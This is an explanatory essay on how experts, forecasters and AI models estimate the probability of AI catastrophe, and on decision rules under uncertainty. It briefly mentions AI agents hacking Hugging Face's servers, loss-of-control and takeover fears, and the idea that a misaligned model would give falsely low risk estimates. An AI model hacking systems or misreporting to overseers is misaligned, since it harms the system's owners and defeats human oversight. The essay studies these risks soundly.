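Without numbers, people can disagree completely without noticing. Arguing against Sobel's bill in UnHerd, the writer Timandra Harkness said it "seems unlikely" that even a superintelligent AI could end all human life. This may not contradict Hubinger, though it sounds as if it does. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) consulted three reviews of how people interpret such words and found that "unlikely" means about 20% on average. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance could therefore agree with Harkness's sentence. She may have meant something closer to one in a million, but readers can't know that without a number.

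Warnings in words have the same problem. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, backed the researchers that week. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers can't tell from this whether he is more or less worried than Hubinger. Later that month, journalist Dan Milmo's *Advanced AI could pose 'catastrophic or existential risks to humanity', Anthropic warns* (2026) covered reports of a similar warning in Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public. An investor who thinks the risk is 0.01% and one who thinks it is 50% could both accept that wording.

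Withholding estimates can also mislead the public. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, people who hear only the official statements will underestimate how worried the builders of AI are. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but they can hold a person to a public estimate. Someone who says only that AI "could" kill everyone never has to revise that claim, but if Hubinger gives an estimate of 2% in 2028, people can ask him what he has learned since 2026.

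Gold recommends warning people and explaining how things could go wrong, without giving a percentage. The explanation would help more than omitting the percentage, because a statement that Anthropic's head of alignment science believes AI could kill all humans relies just as much on his authority without a number. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out, so readers had little except his job by which to judge his estimate. He would have answered much of the criticism by stating the outcome, the deadline, the assumption about superintelligence and his main reason alongside the estimate, though not the objection that nobody can score it.

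### Who gains from the claim?

Many people suspected a commercial motive. Hubinger posted a few weeks before Anthropic expected to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and some readers took his post for "fear marketing". Mark O'Connell (2026) argues in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas add to the hype about AI and help the industry attract investment. Other critics told Axios that the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

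Coxon's case doesn't fit this well. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his equity would have vested, and told a reporter that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the money is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but not that he is right. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, so nobody can make the same argument for him. However, a public admission that the company has no plan for controlling its future product seems unlikely to attract investors. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the staff's replies more shocking than the resignation.

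A company can also gain by understating the danger, since fear may bring lawsuits, restrictions and resignations. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the incentive to overstate or to understate is stronger.

Campaigners benefit from high numbers. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction by superintelligence, drafted Sobel's bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A 10% to 25% chance of the end of all human life makes a stronger case for a ban than a 25% chance of something unspecified. Critics have interests as well. Gold builds AI infrastructure, a business that a ban could hurt. Shendruk's newsletter asks readers for financial support and gains attention from the panic she wants people to ignore.

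A motive, like a bias, is a reason to give someone's number less weight, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. Axios' reporters thought it "reckless" to dismiss people who have seen models that the public hasn't. That access helps insiders judge how capable AI is becoming, which company leaders have forecast fairly well. It helps them less in predicting what a far more capable system would do, because they haven't seen one either.

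### How audiences respond

There is little direct evidence about what such warnings do to people's estimates. One small study comes from Harvard, where Nate Soares gave a talk in March 2026 based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They could match before-and-after answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience.

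The audience arrived worried, and the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
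| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had given similar estimates beforehand. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

One explanation is that the experts had heard the arguments before and so had no reason to change their minds, while the newcomers were learning something. Another is that newcomers tend to move towards whatever a persuasive speaker tells them. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no control group. If Kestin and Soares had randomly assigned some people to a talk by a sceptic, they could have seen whether newcomers moved down by as much.

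Other limits weaken the result further. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of them aren't in the matched sample. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study and is president of an institute that campaigns on the issue. The expert result depends on two people out of ten.

The study also shows how easily people can leave out a condition when they quote a probability. The question asked respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. Anyone who quotes the final median as a 70% chance of catastrophe omits that assumption, and the 70% is only the midpoint of the range respondents ticked.

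Collins and Mandel studied the forecaster's credibility. In their first experiment, 258 Canadian and American adults read a financial adviser's forecast of whether a company's stock would rise substantially. The forecast was "unlikely" or "about a 20% chance" in some versions, and "likely" or "about a 70% chance" in others. Participants imagined acting on the forecast, learned what the stock did, and rated the adviser's accuracy and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

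When the adviser had given the stock a low probability of rising, people found the adviser more credible after a rise if the forecast was a number, and after a fall if it was the word "unlikely". The format made no difference for high probabilities. Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that the stock won't rise, and so suggests that people shouldn't buy, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the chance that it will. Their second experiment confirmed that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers do, but convey the probability less clearly.

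If the same holds for AI, "a 10% chance of extinction" will sound like a call to act and "extinction is unlikely" will sound like reassurance, even though one person could truthfully say both. If humanity is still here in 2036, people may also trust Hubinger less than a colleague who held the same belief but expressed it without a number, though this is a conjecture based on a story about an invented stock.

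The experiments provide only limited evidence on Gold's claim that a percentage makes a speaker seem more expert. Collins and Mandel describe earlier studies by Jenkins, Harris and Lark that found no significant difference in credibility between words and numbers before people learned the outcome. This is weak evidence against Gold's claim, although Collins and Mandel doubt that people in those studies had enough information at that stage.

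Collins and Mandel advise experts to use numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for recommendations. Hubinger's post gave a forecast but no recommendation, and his readers supplied their own recommendations.

### A mathematician changes his mind about looking

Timothy Gowers had avoided the subject of catastrophic AI risk until 2026. In his essay that October, he admits that part of him had resisted thinking about it because he feared it would force moral responsibilities on him. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He compares this to his refusal, long ago, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

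This kind of avoidance differs from the biases that push an estimate up or down, because the person never forms a considered estimate. It may also be common among people who would be good at judging the arguments, since they expect to find a sound argument hard to ignore.

Gowers sorts the debate into layers. The first contains the objections people think of when they start considering the subject, the second the usual replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, arguing mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks his arguments hardly went beyond the first layer, and suspects this is partly why the recording never appeared.

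He then agreed to advise the new safety institute and decided he ought to think harder about the risk. Around the same time, he learned disturbing details of an incident earlier in 2026 in which AI agents hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another mathematician also gave him Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which he read within a day and found better than he had expected from the reviews. He writes that he remains far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view.

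The layers are a useful test for anyone who dismisses or accepts the risk on the first argument they think of. They don't settle who is right, because a standard reply can be a bad one. The sceptics and concerned experts who spent weeks together in 2023 knew each other's replies well and still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. Gowers also got much of his case from a book by two of the most worried people in the field, and the Harvard newcomers got much of theirs from one of the same two people. But Gowers had argued the other side first, and he published his doubts along with his reasons, so readers can check where they disagree with him.

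## Can AI forecasters judge the risk better than people?

Almost everyone who has publicly estimated AI risk has a job, a cause or a reputation that could influence their estimate. AI systems might seem more neutral, and they have become good at forecasting. Since 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus has run regular contests between AI systems and its best human forecasters. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the probabilities that leading AI models give to a global catastrophe.

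### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster, or bot, is built around a large language model, a system like ChatGPT that has learned from an enormous amount of text. Other software has the model divide the question into smaller ones, search the web, read the results and produce a probability with reasons. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans' rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost him $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, but people would have taken far longer to consult as many sources.

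A single run can go wrong, so developers usually combine several. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which a supervisor model reconciles different forecasts of the same event. A statistical formula then corrects the result. One common correction, Platt scaling, changes the odds:

new odds = c × (old odds)^k

Developers choose c and k to make the system's past forecasts fit what happened. If c is 1 and k is 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). A forecast of 1% becomes 0.1%. A correction fitted to ordinary questions can therefore change a very small probability by a factor of ten, and there are few past cases for testing whether that change is right.

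Another common adjustment is to set a minimum and a maximum for every forecast. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by Metaculus, 38% of the prize-winners in an autumn 2025 bot tournament did this, and they tended to score higher than the other winners. This is probably because a bot that misreads one question and answers it with near certainty can lose a season's gains. But a bot that never goes below 1% can win money in such a tournament and still be useless for judging a disaster with a probability of 0.01%.

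### Results against the best human forecasters

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's test of forecasts about real events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means chance could easily explain the differences, though real differences may still exist.

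Half of the test's questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them, although they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for the old forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions,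 such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever measured, are easy to answer from records.

The most serious objection to AI forecasters is that they may be copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that had clearly beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the best people hadn't clearly beaten it either. Copying wouldn't help an AI system forecast human extinction, which has no meaningful market price.

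Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, on 20 August, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. He had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with a company that makes AI forecasting systems.

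The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but they seem to share people's weakness at forecasting AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in September.

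Alexander had also asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose friends and allies have put much of their money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was too unlike those the systems had forecast well. He admitted that this looked bad, because he was rejecting their judgment the first time it seriously challenged his own. His argument about unfamiliar questions also applies to AI forecasts of catastrophe, whether they are high or low.

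### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the institute asks AI models questions about catastrophe. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of ability, with at most one model from each family. At the launch on 11 September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

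Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and the main sources it relied on, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute takes the median of the four answers and repeats the process every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results:

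| Deadline | Global catastrophe caused by AI | Global catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

If the risk stayed at 0.01% a year, it would add up to only about 0.04% by the end of 2030, so the models' answers imply that the yearly risk will grow quickly. Their estimates are also higher than those of the institute's human experts, who a few months earlier had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

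For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must have given estimates between 4.5% and 7.5%. If one of the three higher estimates had matched Opus 5's, the median could have fallen to between 3% and 4.5%. With only four models, changing one can noticeably alter the result even if nothing has happened in the world.

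AIRO also measures how the risk forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model first forecasts the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming faster progress, with a score it had given only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

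Slowing AI progress wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by a similar factor. A high score next March might be a sign that companies are racing and neglecting safety, and the race, rather than the progress itself, could make a catastrophe more likely. Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

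### Rare events in simulated worlds

Rare disasters don't happen often enough in the real world to show whether a forecaster exaggerates their probability, but a simulation can produce enough of them. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used Micropolis, a free version of the city-building game SimCity. They let 15 cities develop without a player and paused each one after 20 and again after 30 game years. They gave 24 AI models a written report on each paused city and asked for the probability of various events, including disasters, over the next three to ten game years.

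To find the true probability of an event, the researchers restarted each paused city 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a plane crashed in 12 of the 1,000 replays, the probability of a crash was about 1.2%. They could then compare a forecast with that probability instead of a single outcome.

On 940 questions, the true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, and it averaged 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated on these questions, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%. More capable models generally overestimated by less. The pattern was similar in the strategy game Freeciv, where the models gave rare events average probabilities of 13% to 34% and the true average was 2%.

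Squared errors barely distinguish between small probabilities, so Lee and colleagues used a different score for rare events. If q is the true probability and f is the forecast, the penalty is

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

The penalty is zero if the forecast equals the true probability. For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, the penalty is 0.42 for a forecast of 30%, 0.025 for a forecast of 5%, and 0.039 for a forecast of 0.1%. By this measure, none of the 24 models did better than a rule that assigns every rare event a probability of 5%.

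That rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers had already picked out the questions with a true probability of 5% or less. A fairer baseline was the average rate of the same event in the other cities, which anyone could calculate without knowing which questions were about rare events. Sixteen of the 24 models beat that baseline.

The models' average forecasts were between about 3 and 20 times the true average, partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. Dividing AIRO's 6% for 2050 by those factors, which would give anything from 1.8% to 0.3%, could therefore overcorrect. Suppose two cities look identical in the summary a forecaster sees, but the true chance of a plane crash is 1% in one and 19% in the other. A forecaster who gives 10% for both has done as well as possible with that information. But only the first city counts as a rare-event question, so the forecaster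 appears to overestimate the risk tenfold. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the replays start from the complete state of the game, while the models see only a summary.

Lee and colleagues also tested models under quite different conditions. They mostly used the lowest reasoning settings and put 50 questions into each prompt, and they found that the size of the bias depended on such details. AIRO's models, by contrast, do their own research. They also seem able to give tiny probabilities, since their median for the next 12 months was 0.01%.

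In other tests the models erred in the opposite direction. For various quantities in Freeciv, they gave a level that each should have exceeded at most 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, the longest horizon reported, the outcomes exceeded that level 56% of the time. In forecasts from historical American measles records, outcomes exceeded the equivalent level 82% of the time at 20 weeks. A forecaster who underestimates how much things can grow could easily underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that depends on rapid AI progress.

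The researchers also used Freeciv to test conditional forecasts. When they revealed a fact that should have noticeably changed a probability, the models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. If the same is true of AIRO, its finding that faster progress means more risk is more trustworthy than the factor of 1.42.

Lee and colleagues compared the models with simple rules, not with people. The models may still be better than people at judging rare events, since people's estimates of small probabilities can change greatly with the wording of a question. Testing this would require people to make forecasts for the same cities.

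### A panel of simulated experts

Some important quantities can't be checked even after the fact. If a criminal uses AI to attack a hospital and fails, nobody learns whether the chance of success was 10% or 60%. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) studied whether AI models could estimate such quantities in place of a Delphi panel of human experts, which typically takes months.

Researchers instruct a model to answer as five different experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. The simulated experts go through the usual Delphi rounds, and another instance of the model acts as the mediator, summarising their answers between rounds.

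Lorenz and Fritz can't check the panel's estimates against the truth, so they look for failures that would rule out a reliable estimator. One such failure would be inaccuracy on similar quantities that people can measure. In one test, the panel received various AI systems' success rates on hacking tasks and had to estimate the rate for a system left off the list. Panels that ran on two leading models were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the other systems' average success rate.

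The estimates should also improve with better evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and of the test, the panel's estimates had a slightly negative correlation with the true rates on two of the three tests. With full information, the correlation rose above 0.9 on both.

Agreement with human experts is only supporting evidence, since the experts may be wrong. When estimating the chance that someone could develop malware with AI help, the panel based on GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by about 17. Agreement was worse on questions further from known cases. For ice-sheet melting by 2300 under strong warming, one AI panel's median estimate was 2.6 times the other's.

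The method hasn't passed any such test on human extinction. A model's success at estimating how often AI systems solve hacking problems is little evidence that it can judge whether a superintelligent system would seize power. The simulated experts are also less varied than their job titles suggest. In a study of ransomware, personas running on the same model differed by an average of only 0.5 percentage points after the mediator's summary, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore warn against treating close agreement within a panel as a sign of certainty.

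### Are AI models independent judges?

Agreement across different models can mislead too. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, using the version without a deadline. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the human researchers, the middle 90% had ranged from 0% to 70%.

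Kauk concludes that the models' answers are probably not independent judgments. The models were trained on much of the same human writing, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Although the people who produced that writing disagree widely, a reader who saw 241 models give answers of roughly 10% might think the question was almost settled.

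The usual formula for averaging shows how little such a crowd may add. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, AIRO's four models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and all 241 of Kauk's models are worth 1.25. Nobody knows the real correlation for questions about catastrophe, but if it is high, adding more models will hardly help.

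Web searches don't solve this problem, because the models find what people have already written, including the mistakes. The institute's launch post for AIRO says Dario Amodei put the chance of human extinction "within the next few decades" at 25%, but his 25% was for things going "really, really badly". A model that reads such pages may treat the misquotation as evidence.

Developers' commercial interests may also bias AI forecasters. All four of AIRO's first models came from two companies that governments may decide to regulate, and a company could train its models to play down the danger or to emphasise it. The results so far show no simple pattern by company, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 at least three times the probability that Anthropic's Opus 5 did. Kauk found that models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, about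 12% where a comparable American model would give 10%. Either training choices or differences in the text the models learned from could explain that gap.

The models are also judging systems like themselves. This might help, since some evidence suggests that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly and can describe tendencies they acquired in training. Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. More capable models may assess the danger better, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Even a model that could describe itself accurately would have little basis for judging systems that don't exist yet. A model whose aims conflicted with human ones would also have a reason to give a falsely low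 estimate, so a low estimate from a model is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Checks that people can't undergo

The best reply to these doubts is that people have most of the same faults and are much harder to examine. Experts also read each other's estimates, copy each other's mistakes and work for companies with a stake in the answer. Researchers can't erase an expert's memory and ask the question again, but Kauk asked every model the same question five times in one day. A single answer was rather unreliable, but the average of five was much better.

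When an AI panel gives a strange answer, researchers can also look for the cause and run the panel again. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their panels' estimates of the payment a criminal would receive were far too low. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount from those who pay, but most of the simulated experts had started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again, and got estimates much closer to those of the human experts. They also added new measurements to the ice-sheet study without reconvening anyone, which lowered one panel's medians by 11% to 28%.

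An AI forecast can be repeatable without being accurate, and the model's written explanation may not reveal what produced the number. The Forecasting Research Institute calls automated forecasting "a promising supplement" to asking people, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Lee and colleagues suggest training models on simulated worlds, where they can learn from their errors on thousands of rare events, but nobody has yet tested whether the improvement would carry over to real forecasts.

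Kauk proposes testing independence more directly by training a model without any published estimates of AI risk and then asking it for its own. If several such models still gave about 10%, they would at least not be repeating a number from their training data. If their answers varied as widely as those of human researchers, that would mean today's models agree because they are repeating the surveys.

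## How can one decide when the probability cannot be pinned down?

A government deciding whether to restrict AI can't wait until estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from forecasters, experts and AI models agree. But if every estimate it takes seriously leads to the same choice, it can act without deciding which estimate is right.

### Thresholds

Suppose a government must choose between restraining AI companies and letting them proceed, before anyone knows whether AI will turn out to be benign or dangerous. Restraint sacrifices 5 units of benefit either way. If AI is dangerous and companies proceed, a catastrophe causes 1,000 units of harm. Restraint prevents four out of five such catastrophes, so its expected loss if AI is dangerous is 5 + 0.2 × 1,000, or 205 units.

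| Choice | Cost if AI is benign | Cost if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 5 | 205 |
| Proceeding | 0 | 1,000 |

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, restraint has an expected cost of 5 + 200p and proceeding has one of 1,000p. Restraint is cheaper when

5 + 200p < 1,000p

which holds for any p above 5/800, or 0.625%. A government that accepts the 3% of the 2022 tournament's AI experts should therefore choose restraint, and so should one that accepts the 25% with which the concerned group began in 2023. If it accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%, it should proceed. The gap between 3% and 25% makes no difference to the decision.

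Suppose restraint means giving up medical cures and economic growth worth 500 units. The total loss under restraint is then 500 if AI is benign and 700 if it is dangerous, and the threshold rises to 500/800, or 62.5%. All three estimates now favour proceeding. If the probability of danger is 3%, restraint is worthwhile only if it gives up no more than 0.03 × 800, or 24 units. Two people who agree on that 3% can therefore reach opposite conclusions about policy because one thinks restraint gives up 5 units and the other thinks it gives up 500.

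They may also disagree about whether restraint works. The general formula is

threshold = cost of restraint / (cost of catastrophe × share of catastrophes prevented)

If restraint meant a loss of 5 but prevented only one catastrophe in ten, the threshold would be 5%, and the experts' 3% estimate would no longer justify restraint.

People also disagree about what counts as a low P(doom). Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because hers was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

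### Rules that need less than a probability

Someone who can't give a single probability may still be able to give a range. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this "bounded uncertainty" and points out that a range is sometimes enough to decide. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. Likewise, if p is between 1% and 25%, restraint is the better choice across the whole range when it costs 5, and the worse choice when it costs 500. But a range from 0.1% to 25% includes 0.625%, the threshold when restraint costs 5, so it doesn't settle the choice at that cost.

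Other rules use no probabilities. The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of restraint is a loss of 205 or 700, depending on the version of the example, and the worst outcome of proceeding is a loss of 1,000. The rule therefore leads to restraint in both versions, and would do so for any cost of restraint below 800.

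Minimax regret favors the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. When restraint costs 500, a government that chooses it will have lost 500 units unnecessarily if AI is benign. A government that proceeds will have lost 300 units more than necessary if AI is dangerous, so proceeding has the smaller worst-case regret. When restraint costs only 5, the greatest regrets are 5 for restraint and 795 for proceeding, so the government should choose restraint. Minimax regret and maximin, which people sometimes confuse, lead to the same choice only in special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

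| Rule | What the user must know | If restraint costs 5 | If restraint costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | All costs and one probability | Restrain above 0.625% | Restrain above 62.5% |
| Range of 1% to 25% | All costs and the limits of the range | Restrain | Proceed |
| Worst case | The worst outcome of each option | Restrain | Restrain |
| Minimax regret | All costs | Restrain | Proceed |

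With two options and two scenarios, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as giving each scenario a 50% chance, although it doesn't use probabilities explicitly. In the example, both approaches favour restraint whenever it costs less than 400. Even the concerned group of 2023 gave AI catastrophe only a 25% chance. Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat outcomes as equally likely merely because nobody knows their probabilities, and that criticism also applies to minimax regret in this case.

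The rule is more useful when researchers can describe many scenarios in detail. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to 100 versions of a climate model. The researchers compared each candidate policy with the best policy for each version, then picked the candidate with the smallest maximum regret. The rule is less useful for advanced AI because nobody has 100 credible models of how it will affect the world.

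A government can also look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever happens. Suppose releasing AI in stages, with safety tests in between, would cost 60 units and prevent 30% of catastrophes. The expected cost would be 60 if AI is benign and 760 if it is dangerous. When full restraint costs 500, staged release is within 60 units of the best option in both cases, and it has the lowest expected cost for any p between 20% and 88%. When full restraint costs only 5, it is better than staged release whether AI is benign or dangerous. To use this approach, people need to know which policies are available, what they cost and how far from the best result is tolerable.

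### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes changing the question that governments ask experts. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone guessing from the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3.

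For AI, an expert would state three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn converts these numbers into a probability with C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost total ignorance. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differed only in how strong they found the evidence against it and how much they thought they didn't know.

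The numbers an analyst gets from several experts depend heavily on what those experts meant. Lohn combines one who is 15% certain of catastrophe with another who is 20% certain, using two standard methods:

| What the experts mean by the rest | Method | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain it won't happen | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
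| They are certain it won't happen | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both combine experts' judgments, but they treat contradictions differently. Dempster's rule removes the contradictory part and scales up what remains, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts mostly read the same research, so logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average, suits them better.

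Lohn's numbers describe the evidence, but someone still has to choose a decision rule. Suppose an adviser gives [0.001, 0.299, 0.7]. By Lohn's formula, the probability is 0.33%, and the government should proceed even if restraint costs only 5. If the government divides the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability is 35.1%, and it should choose restraint. The range from Belief to Plausibility, 0.1% to 70.1%, includes both of the example's thresholds. Lohn expects high Plausibility may lead governments to act more aggressively. That would be a mistake if they treated high Plausibility as evidence of danger, because almost anything people know little about can have high Plausibility.

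Lohn admits that experts may be no more accurate about these numbers than about probabilities. The best part of the proposal is the simpler idea that officials would ask not only how probable a catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is for it and how strong it is against it.

### Precaution

According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, governments should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad when a technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain. On this view, AI is a prime example, and regulating it to reduce the risk is better than waiting for good estimates of the risk.

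The philosopher John Rawls thought the worst-case rule made most sense when nobody could give reliable probabilities, the person choosing cared little about gains beyond what the cautious option guaranteed, and the other options could end in disaster. Stephen Gardiner later used these three conditions to defend precaution in environmental policy. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would sensibly give up the chance of an extra $50.

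Economists objected that only a person with an unlimited aversion to risk would follow such a rule, since it could require giving up a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life to avoid a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known probabilities, while Rawls proposed the rule for cases where they are unknown. But Sunstein also thinks such cases are rare, and that regulators can usually set some limits on the probability. Anyone who is confident that AI catastrophe is less likely than not has set such a limit, so Rawls's reason for ignoring probabilities no longer applies.

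Rawls's condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He advises regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes, and what they would lose by preventing it. They can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities. Precaution is easy to defend when those losses are small, but much harder when they are a hundred times larger. Sunstein thinks one of Gardiner's own examples, genetically modified crops, now looks badly out of date.

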